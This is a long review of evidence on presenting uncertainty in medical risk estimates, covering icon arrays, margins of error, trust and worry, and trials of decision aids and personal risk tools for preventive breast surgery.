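The simplest way to show knowledge uncertainty is to replace the single figure with a range. Genetic counsellors in the east of England already give BRCA carriers a deliberately imprecise lifetime risk of breast cancer, such as 65–79%. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, tested whether pictures help people understand such ranges. They showed 1,300 UK residents a genetic report for Carla, a fictional woman with a harmful BRCA1 variant. The text gave everyone her risks as ranges, such as "about 2 to 5 out of 8 women" for ovarian cancer. Three of the four randomly assigned groups also saw rows of eight female figures, with the range marked by arrows, a gradient from black to grey, or an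 intermediate shade of grey.

| Average knowledge score | Text only | Arrows | Gradient | Shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer is likelier than ovarian cancer (out of 4) | 2.71 | 2.83 | 2.87 | 2.97 |
| Carla's breast cancer risk is raised (out of 4) | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 3.24 |
| Carla's ovarian cancer risk is raised (out of 4) | 2.92 | 3.09 | 2.92 | 2.89 |
| Size of the risks (out of 8) | 3.15 | 3.77 | 3.67 | 3.82 |

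None of the three pictures was clearly better than the others. People who saw any picture did slightly better on the two breast cancer messages than those who saw only text, and remembered the size of the risks better. They still got fewer than half of the questions about size right. Laying the pictures out in a table raised the score on those questions slightly, from 3.61 to 3.89.

These results show that a range does not make an icon array too complicated to be useful. They don't show that people understood the uncertainty, because Recchia and colleagues did not ask how uncertain the numbers seemed and had no comparison group that saw a single figure. Any answer inside the range also counted as correct, so someone who remembered "3 out of 8" for ovarian cancer would have got full marks without knowing that the figure was uncertain.

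Each picture can also mislead. In interviews before the trial, one person thought the grey figures were women who had not had treatment. The arrows avoid that mistake, but the figures beneath them are solid black, like the women who are expected to get cancer. That may be why people who saw the arrows rated Carla's breast cancer as slightly more likely than people who read only text did (5.70 against 5.51 on a seven-point scale). Neither the arrows nor the uniform grey shows that the true value is more likely to lie near the middle of the range than at its ends.

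Women who have had breast cancer find these pictures difficult too. In *Preferences for graphical presentation of probabilities*, Kramer, Lopes Cardozo and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 Dutch survivors about displays for a calculator that predicts cancer in the second breast, using an example patient with a 4% risk over ten years. Eleven of the women thought it important to show knowledge uncertainty, but only four had a good understanding of the icon array that showed it, which used partly coloured figures to represent the interval. Some objected to these figures because "it is not about getting cancer in your legs." Six women would have preferred a fading colour, but in the British trial that design had done no better than the alternatives.

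The women also read meaning into details that had none. One display scattered the four coloured figures among the hundred to show that chance decides who gets cancer. One woman wondered whether a figure in the third row stood for someone who would fall ill in the third year. She understood the arrangement once the interviewer explained it, and suggested adding the explanation to the display. Six women liked the scattered figures, while five preferred the coloured ones grouped together.

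Scattering may still make people more aware of chance. Trevena and colleagues reported that such displays had no significant effect on how large people think a risk is. But *Representing randomness in the communication of individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2012) found that showing randomness made people feel less certain about their risk, especially if the display was dynamic. The differences between formats were significant only among people who were not optimistic by temperament. Someone who feels less certain after seeing random figures may have understood chance better or found the picture confusing.

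### Margins of error and plain statements

A statement about the certainty of evidence can account for bias in the studies, which a margin of error (another name for an uncertainty interval) does not. Holst and colleagues tested both in parallel trials in Norway and the United States. They wrote six summaries of a real study of whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19, and gave each participant one. The summaries described the certainty of the evidence in plain language, in standard GRADE wording, or not at all, and half of the summaries included a margin of error.

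The researchers then asked how sure participants were about the effect of glasses. The right answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". The table shows the share of the 452 Norwegians and 543 Americans in the analysis who chose it.

| Statement about certainty | Margin of error | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not shown | 43% | 21% |
| None | Shown | 46% | 22% |
| Plain language | Not shown | 53% | 37% |
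| Plain language | Shown | 37% | 28% |
| GRADE wording | Not shown | 42% | 33% |
| GRADE wording | Shown | 48% | 22% |

In the two countries combined, plain language raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 44%. Adding a margin of error to the plain statement lowered it to 32%, because more people concluded that the evidence was "very unsure". Readers seem to have counted the two descriptions as separate reasons for doubt.

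Plain language did better at conveying a simpler point, that not enough was known to be sure about glasses. In the United States, the share who agreed with this rose from 67% to 89%. In Norway, 81% already agreed without any statement, which left little room for improvement. None of the wordings helped people understand how uncertain the harms were, which may matter more for surgery than for glasses.

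The margin of error ran from a small benefit to a small harm, and people had to pick the sentence that best described this. Seeing it helped some people, but only 27% of those who had seen it chose correctly, compared with 2% of those who had not. A patient who sees the less favourable estimate for mastectomy has to interpret the same kind of interval, from 6 more deaths per 1,000 women to 21 fewer.

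Explaining what a confidence interval means can help patients understand it. In *Comprehension of confidence intervals*, Rahn, Backhus and colleagues (2016) wrote a story for people with multiple sclerosis in which a farmer estimates the average weight of his apples from small and large samples. In a pilot trial, people who read the story answered 4.8 of six questions correctly, compared with 3.8 for those who read a standard explanation (a difference of 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.7). Only 64 of about 1,000 people invited finished, so these were unusually willing readers. In earlier interviews, many patients had trouble explaining the material in their own words, which is a harder test than multiple choice. Software could offer such a story to anyone who wants it, but few patients will probably read several pages before a consultation.

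Plain statements can also fail. Büchter and colleagues gave Germans one of eight versions of a short text about Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus. In one version, studies "show" that the drug can help, while in the others, studies "indicate" that it may help. Most of these others added one to three reasons for doubt: the studies were small, the participants had all worked in loud places, and the manufacturer had not published all its results.

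Using "indicate" instead of "show" did not significantly change how effective people thought the drug was, and neither did varying the kind of doubt. Of people who read three reasons for doubt, 47% thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those who read two. But the group that read three did not differ significantly from the group that read one, so this is weak evidence that giving more reasons makes people more doubtful.

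Büchter and colleagues conclude that even a great deal of stated uncertainty had little impact. Their counts suggest a somewhat larger effect when the two most different versions are compared. Of those who read that studies "show" a benefit, 67% thought that the drug could or might help, compared with 53% of those who read all three reasons for doubt. The difference of 13 percentage points has an interval of about 4 to 23, but it is less reliable than the interval suggests because the comparison was unplanned and chosen after seeing the results.

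Part of the difficulty may be that people don't separate the size of an effect from the quality of the evidence for it. About three in ten readers called the benefit unclear even when the text expressed no doubt. They may have been thinking of chance uncertainty, because the drug would not help many patients. The numbers may also have distracted readers from the warnings, which came after them. Büchter and colleagues suggest opening with the quality of the evidence, since psychological research has found that information influences people less when they learn beforehand that its source is unreliable.

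### Numeracy and education

People who are good with numbers understand risk information better in almost any format. In the British trial, numeracy and health literacy predicted knowledge of Carla's risks more strongly than seeing a picture did. Half of the participants were in the lowest of four numeracy groups, which is normal for the general public. Pictures helped people with low numeracy about as much as they helped everyone else. They helped people who had not completed upper secondary school more than they helped other participants on two of the three basic messages, but Recchia and colleagues did not plan that analysis in advance.

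Holst and colleagues looked for similar differences and found no convincing evidence that numeracy or education changed the effect of any format. About half of their participants failed at least one of three numeracy questions. The trials were too small to rule out moderate differences, but they don't support the idea that intervals work well only for educated patients, and most graduates probably misread intervals too.

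A good explanation might also reduce the advantage of being numerate. Among people with multiple sclerosis who read the standard text, those with better numeracy understood intervals better (a correlation of 0.47), but this link was absent among those who read about the apples. The finding is tentative because the trial had 64 people and a software error left only two of the five numeracy questions usable.

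### Worry and trust

*Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2011) provides the main evidence that intervals worry people. In two online experiments, the researchers gave adults aged 40 and over an imaginary personal risk of bowel cancer, either as a single figure or with an interval around it. In the first experiment, with 240 people, the interval increased worry about cancer. The increase was larger when the interval was in words and numbers than when it was in a picture, and among people who were less optimistic. In the second experiment, with 135 people, the researchers used fuller descriptions and pictures, and the text and picture formats had similar effects.

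The interval also made people respond less to information about how their risk compared with other people's. That could help a woman whose risk is above average but too low to justify surgery, or harm her if the comparison is the only part she would have understood.

Worry about cancer may make a patient more inclined to have surgery, while doubt about the treatment may make her less inclined. In their 2011 experiments, Han and colleagues presented uncertainty about the risk, while Holst and colleagues presented uncertainty about the benefit. A program for preventive surgery may have to show both kinds of uncertainty, and adding the effects from separate experiments is a poor way to predict how patients would react.

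Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024), in *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, point out that earlier experiments have frequently found that admitting uncertainty had no effect on trust. In one, 66% of people thought that a source seemed more honest because it discussed uncertainty. Developers often fear that users will trust them less, and other experiments did find a loss of trust when the uncertainty was very large or when the source described the evidence as poor. Admitting doubt can make an expert seem more honest but less competent, and these effects may cancel out.

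In the trials in Norway and the United States, the wording made little difference to trust, except that a margin of error lowered trust among Norwegians when it came with a statement about certainty. German readers gave the Oroxil text almost the same rating whether it expressed no doubt (3.51 out of 5) or gave three reasons for doubt (3.52).

Patients can trust a weak tool too much. The Dutch survivors gave the second-breast calculator a median trust score of 5 out of 6, although it ranks a pair of patients correctly only about 63% of the time, and in a new hospital the figure could be anywhere from 52% to 74%. Many of the women trusted the calculator because they trusted science in general. A logo or a mention of "a very large dataset" might have impressed them more than the calculator's performance.

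People seem to react worse to disagreement between sources than to a range. Shou, Gulliver and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Investigation of Treatment Decisions under Ambiguity and Conflict*, gave 805 Australians information about imaginary COVID-19 treatments. Conflicting information reduced trust in the sources and willingness to take a treatment, compared with precise or ambiguous information. Describing the results as losses rather than gains had similar effects. The effects of conflict and loss framing may both be stronger in people who are anxious or dislike risk, presumably including many patients considering preventive surgery.

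*Conflictive Uncertainty* reports an experiment with a similar result, in which people rated their certainty that a medicine worked at 33 out of 100 when they read conflicting information about it, compared with 45 when the information was ambiguous. Calling the sources doctors made them more credible, but conflict still lowered their credibility rating from 62 to 51.

Patients considering mastectomy are likely to encounter this kind of conflict between studies. The Danish, Swedish and Manchester cohorts imply that the operation prevents about 9, 14 and 20 cancers per 100 women over ten years, respectively. It would be better for a program to give the range, "about 9 to 20", with a sentence explaining that the women in these studies differed in age and that the researchers counted different cancers. The range alone would probably upset fewer people than three studies that disagree, but a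 patient will discover the disagreement anyway if her surgeon quotes 20 and a website quotes 9. Shou and colleagues advise doctors to find out what else their patients have read.

### What people say they would do

Most of these experiments also asked people what they would choose. In Norway, 23% of people who read the glasses summary without a statement of uncertainty said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge of COVID-19. Plain language, with or without the margin of error, lowered that share by 14 to 19 percentage points. In the United States, the share without a statement of uncertainty was 36%, and a statement about certainty combined with a margin of error lowered it by about 21 points.

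These falls in interest may be appropriate, because people should be less keen on a treatment when the evidence for it is poor. But some came without better understanding. In Norway, GRADE wording without a margin lowered interest by about 16 points and left the share who understood the uncertainty unchanged at 42%. Americans who read GRADE wording with a margin reacted in much the same way. They seem to have picked up a general sense of doubt and become less interested in the treatment. A patient who declines surgery for this reason has not made an informed choice, even if declining is right for her.

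In the German experiment, by contrast, people's intention to take the drug barely changed. On a scale from 1 (definitely not take Oroxil) to 5 (definitely take it), they averaged 3.32 after reading that studies "show" a benefit and 3.20 after reading three reasons for doubt. The scenario probably explains part of this. People had to imagine having tinnitus that several other treatments had failed to relieve, and trying an uncertain drug makes sense when there is no proven alternative. A BRCA1 carrier has an alternative, so uncertainty about the operation might influence her choice more.

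People may also react to the reason for the uncertainty. In an article on ambiguity in medical decisions, Jillian O'Rourke Stuart notes that some experiments have found more interest in treatments with ambiguous odds, but few have studied whether the explanation for the ambiguity matters. It is easier to stay hopeful after hearing "the studies were small" than after hearing "the company has not published all its results." It seems safest for software to state the reason as neutrally as possible.

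However, when Lacey, Lacey and Bayal, in *Context Matters*, gave people imaginary cancer scenarios with different chances of dying after surgery or under watchful waiting, they found a bias towards surgery regardless of those chances. If people discount the odds of dying, they may also ignore the uncertainty interval around an estimated benefit. But the bias may be weaker for preventive surgery, because a healthy BRCA carrier has no cancer to remove.

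### Should software show intervals by default?

Doctors and developers don't agree on whether to show an interval around a predicted risk. The calculators CRASH and IMPACT, for instance, both predict outcomes after a serious head injury, but only CRASH gives intervals. For one example patient, it gives a 59% chance of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 48% to 69%.

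Riley, Collins and colleagues want developers to calculate an interval for every prediction, but they advise against showing it to patients by default. They argue that patients often struggle with a single risk estimate and already have to accept that nobody knows who will be affected. An interval gives them another uncertainty to deal with, and it might make them anxious or reduce their trust in the doctor. Whether the interval matters also depends on the patient. They cite the International Patient Decision Aids Standards collaboration, which also urges caution.

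Some of the patients they consulted wanted more information about uncertainty. One member of a group concerned with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant saying that a patient had "a 70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable that figure could have been. This person called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty in a prediction. An interval around the 70% could have answered only part of that question, because even if the figure were exact, no one could know whether a particular patient would survive.

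The public is divided too over how to present uncertainty. *Assessment of German Public Attitudes Toward Health Communications* asked 2,011 people which of four messages about the pandemic they preferred. The most popular, chosen by 32%, expressed uncertainty in both words and numbers. But 25% chose the message that said there was no uncertainty, and another 21% chose one that didn't mention it. Any single default will therefore disappoint many people, though the fact that some prefer false certainty isn't a good reason to give it to them.

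The experiments support the argument that intervals are hard to understand. In the glasses study, nearly three in four people misread the margin of error, and adding it to a plain statement erased most of what people learned from the statement alone. The argument about anxiety has less support. Worry did increase among people given an imaginary bowel cancer risk, but van der Bles and colleagues conclude from a wider review that communicating knowledge uncertainty does not necessarily affect people negatively. The evidence on trust is also too mixed to justify withholding uncertainty from patients.

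Leaving out the uncertainty can also cause misunderstandings. The glasses summary without a margin of error gave people no way to know how precise the estimate was, but only 5% chose the correct answer, "don't know", when asked about it. If patients tend to assume that a single figure is precise, few will think to ask for an interval, so an interval shown only on request will rarely reach the people who need it.

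False certainty can also reduce trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), 328 British adults read either a certain or an uncertain government message about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, and then received conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to be vaccinated fell more among those who had read the certain version, with a difference of about a third of a standard deviation for intention. A woman who hears that mastectomy saves lives could lose trust in a similar way if she then reads, perhaps after the irreversible operation, that the Manchester researchers found surveillance unlikely to compromise survival.

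Most of the evidence against disclosing uncertainty concerns intervals shown without explanation, and software can convey uncertainty without an interval. The better default for preventive surgery is a short, plain statement next to the absolute figures, with the interval and an explanation of it available to patients who want them. For the BRCA1 carrier, it could read: "We are fairly sure that surgery prevents most breast cancers. We are much less sure how many lives it saves." Nobody has tested that wording, and more than half of the people who read the plain statement tested by Holst and colleagues still answered incorrectly. But the wording would at least alert her to an uncertainty she could ask about.

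If the interval could change a patient's decision, the software should show it without her having to ask. It could change the decision of the woman who would accept at most six operations to prevent one cancer, but it would distract someone who would accept 20. The software can distinguish these patients only if it has first collected their preferences, so a calculator that only displays a risk cannot determine when to hide the interval.

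Büchter and colleagues raise the more radical option of calling an effect unclear, without giving its size, when the evidence is of low or very low certainty. This would apply to the effect of mastectomy on deaths. Patients would not read too much into an uncertain number, but they could take "unclear" to mean anything from no benefit to a very large one. The software can avoid this by giving an upper limit on the benefit. For BRCA1 carriers, that limit is about 17 in 1,000, the number who would die of breast cancer within ten years under surveillance.

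### From online panels to people facing surgery

Most participants in these experiments had little at stake. They imagined wearing glasses or taking a tablet, either of which they could have stopped the next day. They also had little reason to concentrate. Holst and colleagues excluded 187 of the 730 Americans they had randomised, for reasons including failed attention checks and finishing in under three minutes. A woman deciding whether to have her breasts removed has weeks to think and a doctor to question, so she may understand more than these participants did, but fear may make it harder for her to take in what she reads.

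Panel members can also start with different beliefs from patients. Of the British participants' 447 wrong answers about how many women like Carla would get breast cancer, 437 were too low. Women with a family history of breast cancer tend to overestimate their risk, even after counselling, according to *The effectiveness of a graphical presentation in addition to a frequency format*. A display that corrects underestimates may not help these women, or may make them overestimate more. Recchia and colleagues are fairly hopeful that it would help, because icon arrays without ranges have helped women who overestimated their risk. It is unknown whether adding ranges would reduce or remove this benefit.

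How hypothetical a scenario feels may affect the results. In their 2024 experiments, Recchia and colleagues used a realistic online tool and asked people to choose between monitoring a kidney tumour and having part of the kidney removed. They measured how hypothetical the situation felt because earlier research suggests that people trust information more when a situation feels closer to them. If so, real patients may trust a program more than panel members do, and an overconfident estimate could do more harm in a clinic than in an online experiment.

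Even the Dutch survivors were not facing the choice of whether to remove the second breast when they were interviewed, on average about nine years after their diagnosis. The 16 who had kept it said nobody had discussed removing it during their original treatment. The survivors' confusion over half-coloured figures is still useful evidence, because a patient under more pressure is unlikely to find the same picture easier.

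Findings about misunderstanding therefore probably apply to real treatment decisions better than findings about worry or choice do. If people misread an interval in a hypothetical choice about glasses, developers should expect patients to misread one about surgery unless someone explains it. But a 16-point fall in willingness to wear glasses is almost no help in estimating how many women would decline a mastectomy. That estimate requires trials with patients who are actually deciding whether to have the surgery.

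## What decision aids and risk counselling change in real consultations

Patients who use a decision aid usually understand their options and risks better, but they choose surgery about as often as patients without one. This evidence comes from trials with people facing real decisions, which most participants in online experiments are not. Whether the similar rate of surgery counts as a failure depends on what the information was supposed to do.

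### Where a number enters the consultation

In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose together from the evidence and the patient's values. The clinician first explains that there is a choice and that leaving things as they are is one option. They go through the likely benefits and harms of each option, and the clinician asks what matters most to the patient. They then choose, or agree to decide later.

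A risk estimate from software belongs in the discussion of benefits and harms. A woman told she has a 4% chance of cancer in her other breast over ten years has to judge whether avoiding most of that risk is worth a permanently numb chest. But the estimate can also influence the decision much earlier, if a "high risk" label prompts the doctor to mention surgery or a patient who has seen her score decides before the consultation.

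Many consultations don't follow these steps. *Interventions for increasing the use of shared decision making by healthcare professionals* (Politi, Thomson and colleagues) states that clinicians have not yet widely adopted the approach. *Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy Consensus Statement from the American Society of Breast Surgeons* (Boughey, Attai and colleagues, 2016) cites surveys of women who had the healthy breast removed. Roughly half (45–57%) said they had made the decision mainly on their own, and 15–38% said they had shared it. Only half of patients recalled a doctor giving reasons against the operation.

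*Decisional Conflict About Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy in Patients with Breast Cancer* (Park, 2026) surveyed 167 Korean patients considering this surgery. Of these, 76% had clinically significant decisional conflict, meaning they felt unsure, uninformed or unclear about their own values. Women without a BRCA variant, who have the least to gain, had more conflict than carriers (44.2 against 29.3) and reported less shared decision-making. Poor consultations may cause the conflict, but women who feel torn may also remember their consultations as worse than they were.

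### What decision aids change on average

A decision aid is a leaflet, website or program that sets out the options, their outcomes and the values at stake. The latest Cochrane review of these aids, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 different decisions. The table gives its main results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

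| Outcome | With a decision aid, compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | 107 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as common (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | 58 |
| Conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as common (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 |
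| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as common (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 |

The reviewers rate the evidence as high-certainty for every row except the last, which is moderate. The aids made no difference to regret, and using one during the consultation added only a minute and a half.

*Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (Cheng, Bansback and colleagues, 2023) is the better source on which treatment people choose. It pooled 58 trials of decision support for planned operations, with 14,981 adults. People who received the support chose the more invasive treatment 0.97 times as often as the others, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.04, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. The effect varied with the type of surgery, though, and most of the trials were about gynaecological, obstetric or orthopaedic operations.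 A woman considering surgery on a healthy breast, to prevent a cancer she would probably never get, may respond differently to learning the odds than a woman seeking relief from a painful hip.

Few of the decision aids in use include information about how reliable their numbers are. *Communicating uncertainty in benefits and harms* (Bansback, Bell and colleagues, 2017) examined 460 aids from five online collections and extracted 8,956 statements about uncertain outcomes. Almost all the aids described chance uncertainty, usually in a phrase such as "treatment may cause side effects", and 44% gave at least one frequency, such as 2 in 100. Nearly half did not mention knowledge uncertainty, and few of the others gave a range.

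Harrison, Spooner and colleagues (2016) point out in *HOW IS UNCERTAINTY IN RISKS AND BENEFITS PRESENTED*, an earlier version of the same work, that the international standards for decision aids recommend describing the uncertainty in the evidence. They counted 26 different ways of describing the two kinds of uncertainty together, which suggests that developers had no agreed method to follow. A later, much smaller check found no improvement. None of the 14 leaflets and booklets about a blood test for prostate cancer in *Systematic evaluation of written health information on PSA based screening in Germany* gave a confidence interval.

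If the aids in the Cochrane trials were similar, the review mostly measured the effect of giving patients the numbers without explaining how reliable they are.

### The GET FACTS trial

*Genetic Testing for All Breast Cancer Patients* (Weiss, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested a personal risk tool with women newly diagnosed with cancer in one breast. The trial, called GET FACTS, randomised 400 patients with an average age of 54 at a single American cancer centre between June 2020 and the end of 2022. All had genetic testing and saw a genetic counsellor before surgery. In one group, the counsellor used the tool to show each patient her own risk of cancer in the other breast. The second group received standard counselling, without a personal risk figure.

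*A Clinical Decision Support Tool to Predict Contralateral Breast Cancer Risk* (Braun and Huang, 2025) describes a tool that uses an older version of Sajal and colleagues' calculator for women without a harmful variant. For carriers of a variant in one of six genes, the tool uses only the gene, the woman's current age and her age at diagnosis. Its report includes a graph of her risk at every age up to 85, an icon array of her lifetime risk, and a table of her risk at five-year intervals.

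Patients answered the two main questions before and after counselling, according to a website that reproduces trial registrations (Syfrah, 2020). They estimated their chance of developing cancer in the other breast by the age of 80, in steps of ten percentage points, and rated how likely they were to choose removal of both breasts, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

Before counselling, both groups tended to overestimate their risk. Afterwards, those who had seen the tool gave more accurate figures. The adjusted difference between the groups was 9.5 (interval 2.5 to 16.5), or about one step on the answer scale if the unit is percentage points. But the groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought a second cancer was, how inclined they were to have the healthy breast removed, or how many had it removed.

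"Accurate" here means close to the figure that the tool or a similar model calculated. The women who did better had just seen such a figure, so the result shows that they remembered it, but not that it was right. Braun and Huang acknowledge that nobody has been able to validate the part of the tool that covers carriers, because reliable rates of second cancers don't exist for most of the genes. For a BRCA2 carrier diagnosed before 40, the tool gives a lifetime risk above 85%. The study behind that estimate had an interval from 25% to 98%, and the genetic counsellors who helped to build the tool doubted the result.

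Patients did not see that interval. The tool's advisory board decided that the intervals for most of the genes were so wide that they would be too confusing to show during counselling. Instead, it suggested wording that counsellors could use to explain the uncertainty. Braun and Huang hope to add intervals that the user can switch on or off. The board's worry is reasonable because people often misread intervals. But if a woman leaves the clinic believing that her risk is 85%, when the data would also fit 30%, what she has learned is less useful than the trial's measure of accuracy suggests.

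### Did the tool really leave surgery unchanged?

EBSCO's *Visually Aided Genetic Counseling*, a critical appraisal of the trial, gives surgery rates of 18.5% and 11.2% for the two groups but does not state which rate belongs to which group. The higher rate probably belongs to the group that used the tool. Weiss and colleagues analysed 346 patients, and if they knew whether each one had surgery, the two percentages fit only 31 operations among 168 women and 20 among 178. More women dropped out of the group that used the tool, so it was probably the smaller one.

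On those counts, 7 more women in every 100 had the healthy breast removed after seeing their personal risk, with an interval from almost exactly no difference to about 15 more. The difference could easily be chance, but concluding that the tool has no effect would be at least as wrong as concluding that it encourages surgery. Given these results, a large fall in surgery is unlikely and a sizeable rise is quite possible.

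Weiss and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a change in risk estimates, not in the surgery rate. They would have needed roughly 1,400 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the surgery rate from 15% to 10%. The rate also had little room to fall, since about 85% of the women in the trial kept the healthy breast.

In EBSCO, the researchers left 54 of the 400 women out of the analysis, and more of these women came from the group that used the tool. If women who found the figures confusing or upsetting were more likely to drop out, the results would make the tool look better than it is.

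### Why a better estimate might not change the decision

The trial did not test why patients chose as they did, but other studies help in judging the possible explanations.

Many women evidently change their minds about removing the healthy breast between the diagnosis and the operation. Boughey and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of women without an inherited risk were interested in the removal at first, but only 10% went on to have it. Patients may have decided before they saw the counsellor, but this probably explains less than it seems to. Either something other than a personal risk figure persuades women to change their minds, or ordinary counselling already gives them enough information to drop the idea. If ordinary counselling is enough, the tool came too late to add much.

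A more likely explanation is that patients have reasons for surgery unrelated to the size of their risk. In a survey of women under 40 that Boughey and colleagues cite, 95% said that peace of mind was a highly important reason for removing the healthy breast. Symmetry also matters to some women. A patient who dreads yearly mammograms will dread them whether her risk is 5% or 15%. Oncology News' *Personalised genetic risk counselling improves understanding but not surgical decisions* lists family history and clinicians' recommendations as other possible influences.

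The patients' sense of their risk fits this explanation. In *Risk Counseling Tools for Contralateral Breast Cancer Risk After Genetic Testing*, a commentary that accompanied the trial, Beck, Wilke and Lizarraga (2026) point out that women who saw the tool could state their risk more accurately as a number, but were no less likely to describe a second cancer as likely. A patient can remember that her risk is 8% and still feel that 8% is a lot.

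The tool also left out the fact that the operation does not seem to help most women without a BRCA variant live longer. This might have mattered most, because 94% of the young women in the same survey gave living longer as a highly important reason for the operation. Giannakeas (2024) notes that studies have not shown fewer deaths from breast cancer after removal of both breasts. In a cohort followed for 20 years, 8.5% of women had died of breast cancer after a double mastectomy, 9.1% after a single mastectomy, and 8.5% after an operation that removed only the tumour (Advisory Board, 2024).

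GET FACTS showed patients their risk of a second cancer, but not how surgery would change their chance of survival. A woman who learned that her risk was 10% rather than 30% could still believe that the operation would save her life if she were among that 10%. Correcting that belief seems more likely to change her decision than correcting her estimate of the risk. In their discussion guide for surgeons, Boughey and colleagues do say plainly that the operation "will not improve your cure rate for your known cancer".

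Nobody has yet shown that adding survival figures to a personal risk tool changes what women choose. MD Anderson Cancer Center has been testing an online tool that gives the possible gain in life expectancy as well as the risk of a second cancer, but FindATrial's *A tool to help patients decide on contralateral prophylactic mastectomy* lists an expected enrolment of only 15. A larger project on CONSYDER, a tool for young women, has funding from the US National Institutes of Health, according to FindATrial's *Improving surgical decision-making for young women with breast cancer*.

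Some information does seem to affect surgery. *Earlier Genetic Testing Predicts Bilateral Mastectomy in Young BRCA Carriers* (Painter, 2026) reports that among carriers aged 40 or younger with early breast cancer, the strongest predictor of having both breasts removed was learning the genetic result before or at diagnosis. Women who learn later may already have had a smaller operation and not want another, and women who seek testing early may already be more inclined to surgery. A positive test is also a much simpler message than a percentage.

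Beck and colleagues are concerned that offering genetic tests to every patient could increase the number of operations with little benefit, because women who are tested are more likely to have the healthy breast removed whatever the result. They thought a tool like this one might help prevent that, but the trial provided no evidence that it does.

### Aids for people who have never had the disease

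BRCA carriers without cancer face the decision most like that of the 38-year-old woman in the running example. Krassuski, Vennedey and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of decision aids for female BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers*, found only a few trials of aids for carriers, and some of these trials also included women who had already had cancer. They rated most of the randomised studies at high risk of bias.

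In the largest trial with usable results, US researchers randomised 214 carriers to usual care alone or with an interactive CD-ROM containing personal risk graphs and an exercise for weighing the options. Among women who were undecided at the start, those who used the program had less decisional conflict and about three times the odds of reaching a decision (interval 1.6 to 5.9). The program had no measurable benefit for women who had already decided. This difference between undecided and decided women is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that software should check whether a patient is still deciding before offering help.

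Some women would do better to wait for a test result or a new study, so reaching a decision is not always an improvement. A fair trial would count a considered choice to postpone surgery as a decision.

A Canadian trial of a booklet in 150 carriers without cancer found no effect on conflict or knowledge. After three months both groups scored 89.9 out of 100 on the knowledge test, leaving little room for improvement. In another trial, all the women received an educational booklet, and half also received personal curves of their chance of survival and of breast cancer. Those who saw the curves were more satisfied with their decisions (31.2 against 26.2), but the comparison involved only 27 women. This is very weak evidence for deciding whether to show survival curves to carriers, and it provides no evidence about showing the uncertainty around them.

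The evidence on implanted heart devices is also indirect. Cheng and colleagues include two American trials of decision aids for people considering a left ventricular assist device, a pump that helps a failing heart. One trial lost a third of its 248 participants and the other lost 45% of its 98. Even without these dropouts, the results would be a poor guide to decisions about preventive defibrillators, because the trial patients were already very ill, while many candidates for a preventive defibrillator feel fairly well.

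A much newer trial, *Cluster randomized controlled trial of decision support for breast cancer chemoprevention, MiCHOICE* (Crew, Anderson and Arnold, 2026), tested decision support for drugs that lower the risk of breast cancer and that patients can stop taking. The women in the trial had abnormal breast tissue that raises this risk. The researchers randomised whole clinics either to give patients an online aid called RealRisks and clinicians a separate tool, or to use standard educational material. The main outcome was informed choice, meaning that a woman had adequate knowledge and made a decision that matched her attitude to the drugs.

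| Outcome in MiCHOICE | Decision support | Standard education | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed choice at 6 months | 35% | 27% | 0.20 |
| Informed choice at 12 months | 37% | 25% | 0.05 |
| Accurate idea of breast cancer risk at 6 months | 31% | 21% | 0.03 |
| Adequate knowledge of the drugs at 6 months | 33% | 23% | 0.04 |
| Started a drug by 12 months | 50% | 52% | not given |

As in GET FACTS, women knew somewhat more but acted much the same. Informed choice was 1.3 times as common with decision support at six months, but this estimate is uncertain because the analysis included only 287 women. The data are consistent with anything from slightly less common to nearly twice as common, a range that includes the Cochrane average of 1.75.

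The low figures in both groups are more striking than the difference between them. Two-thirds of the women who had the aid still did not know enough about the drugs to count as informed, and half of all the women started taking one of the drugs. Lack of knowledge was apparently the main obstacle to informed choice, since about the same share of women made an informed choice as had adequate knowledge. If software for decisions about preventive surgery did no better, many women would have an irreversible operation without understanding what it could do for them.

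### Training clinicians to explain the numbers

Patients usually hear an estimate from a doctor or counsellor, who may explain it badly or leave it out. *Effect of a prediction tool and communication skills training on communication* (van de Water, Kuijper and colleagues, 2023) reports the Dutch SOURCE trial, in which 31 clinicians received a prediction tool and training in how to use it. The tool shows personal estimates of survival and complications for people with cancer of the oesophagus or stomach. The training consisted of an online course, two group sessions and individual feedback.

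Each clinician consulted with an actor once before the training and once after. Coders who did not know which consultation came first rated how precisely the clinician described the outcomes of treatment. Precision rose significantly, with a median gain of 6.9 points. The lower quartile of the gain was just below zero, so about a quarter of the clinicians became no more precise. Every clinician received both the tool and the training, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

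The rating scale gave four points to a statement such as "50% of people" and one point to "I don't know". Giving more points for precision could push clinicians towards a confident "15 in 1,000" for the effect of mastectomy on deaths, when "we don't know exactly, but at most about 17 in 1,000" is a better answer. Van de Water and colleagues also recorded separately whether clinicians mentioned uncertainty. A trial of software for preventive surgery should make that one of its main outcomes.

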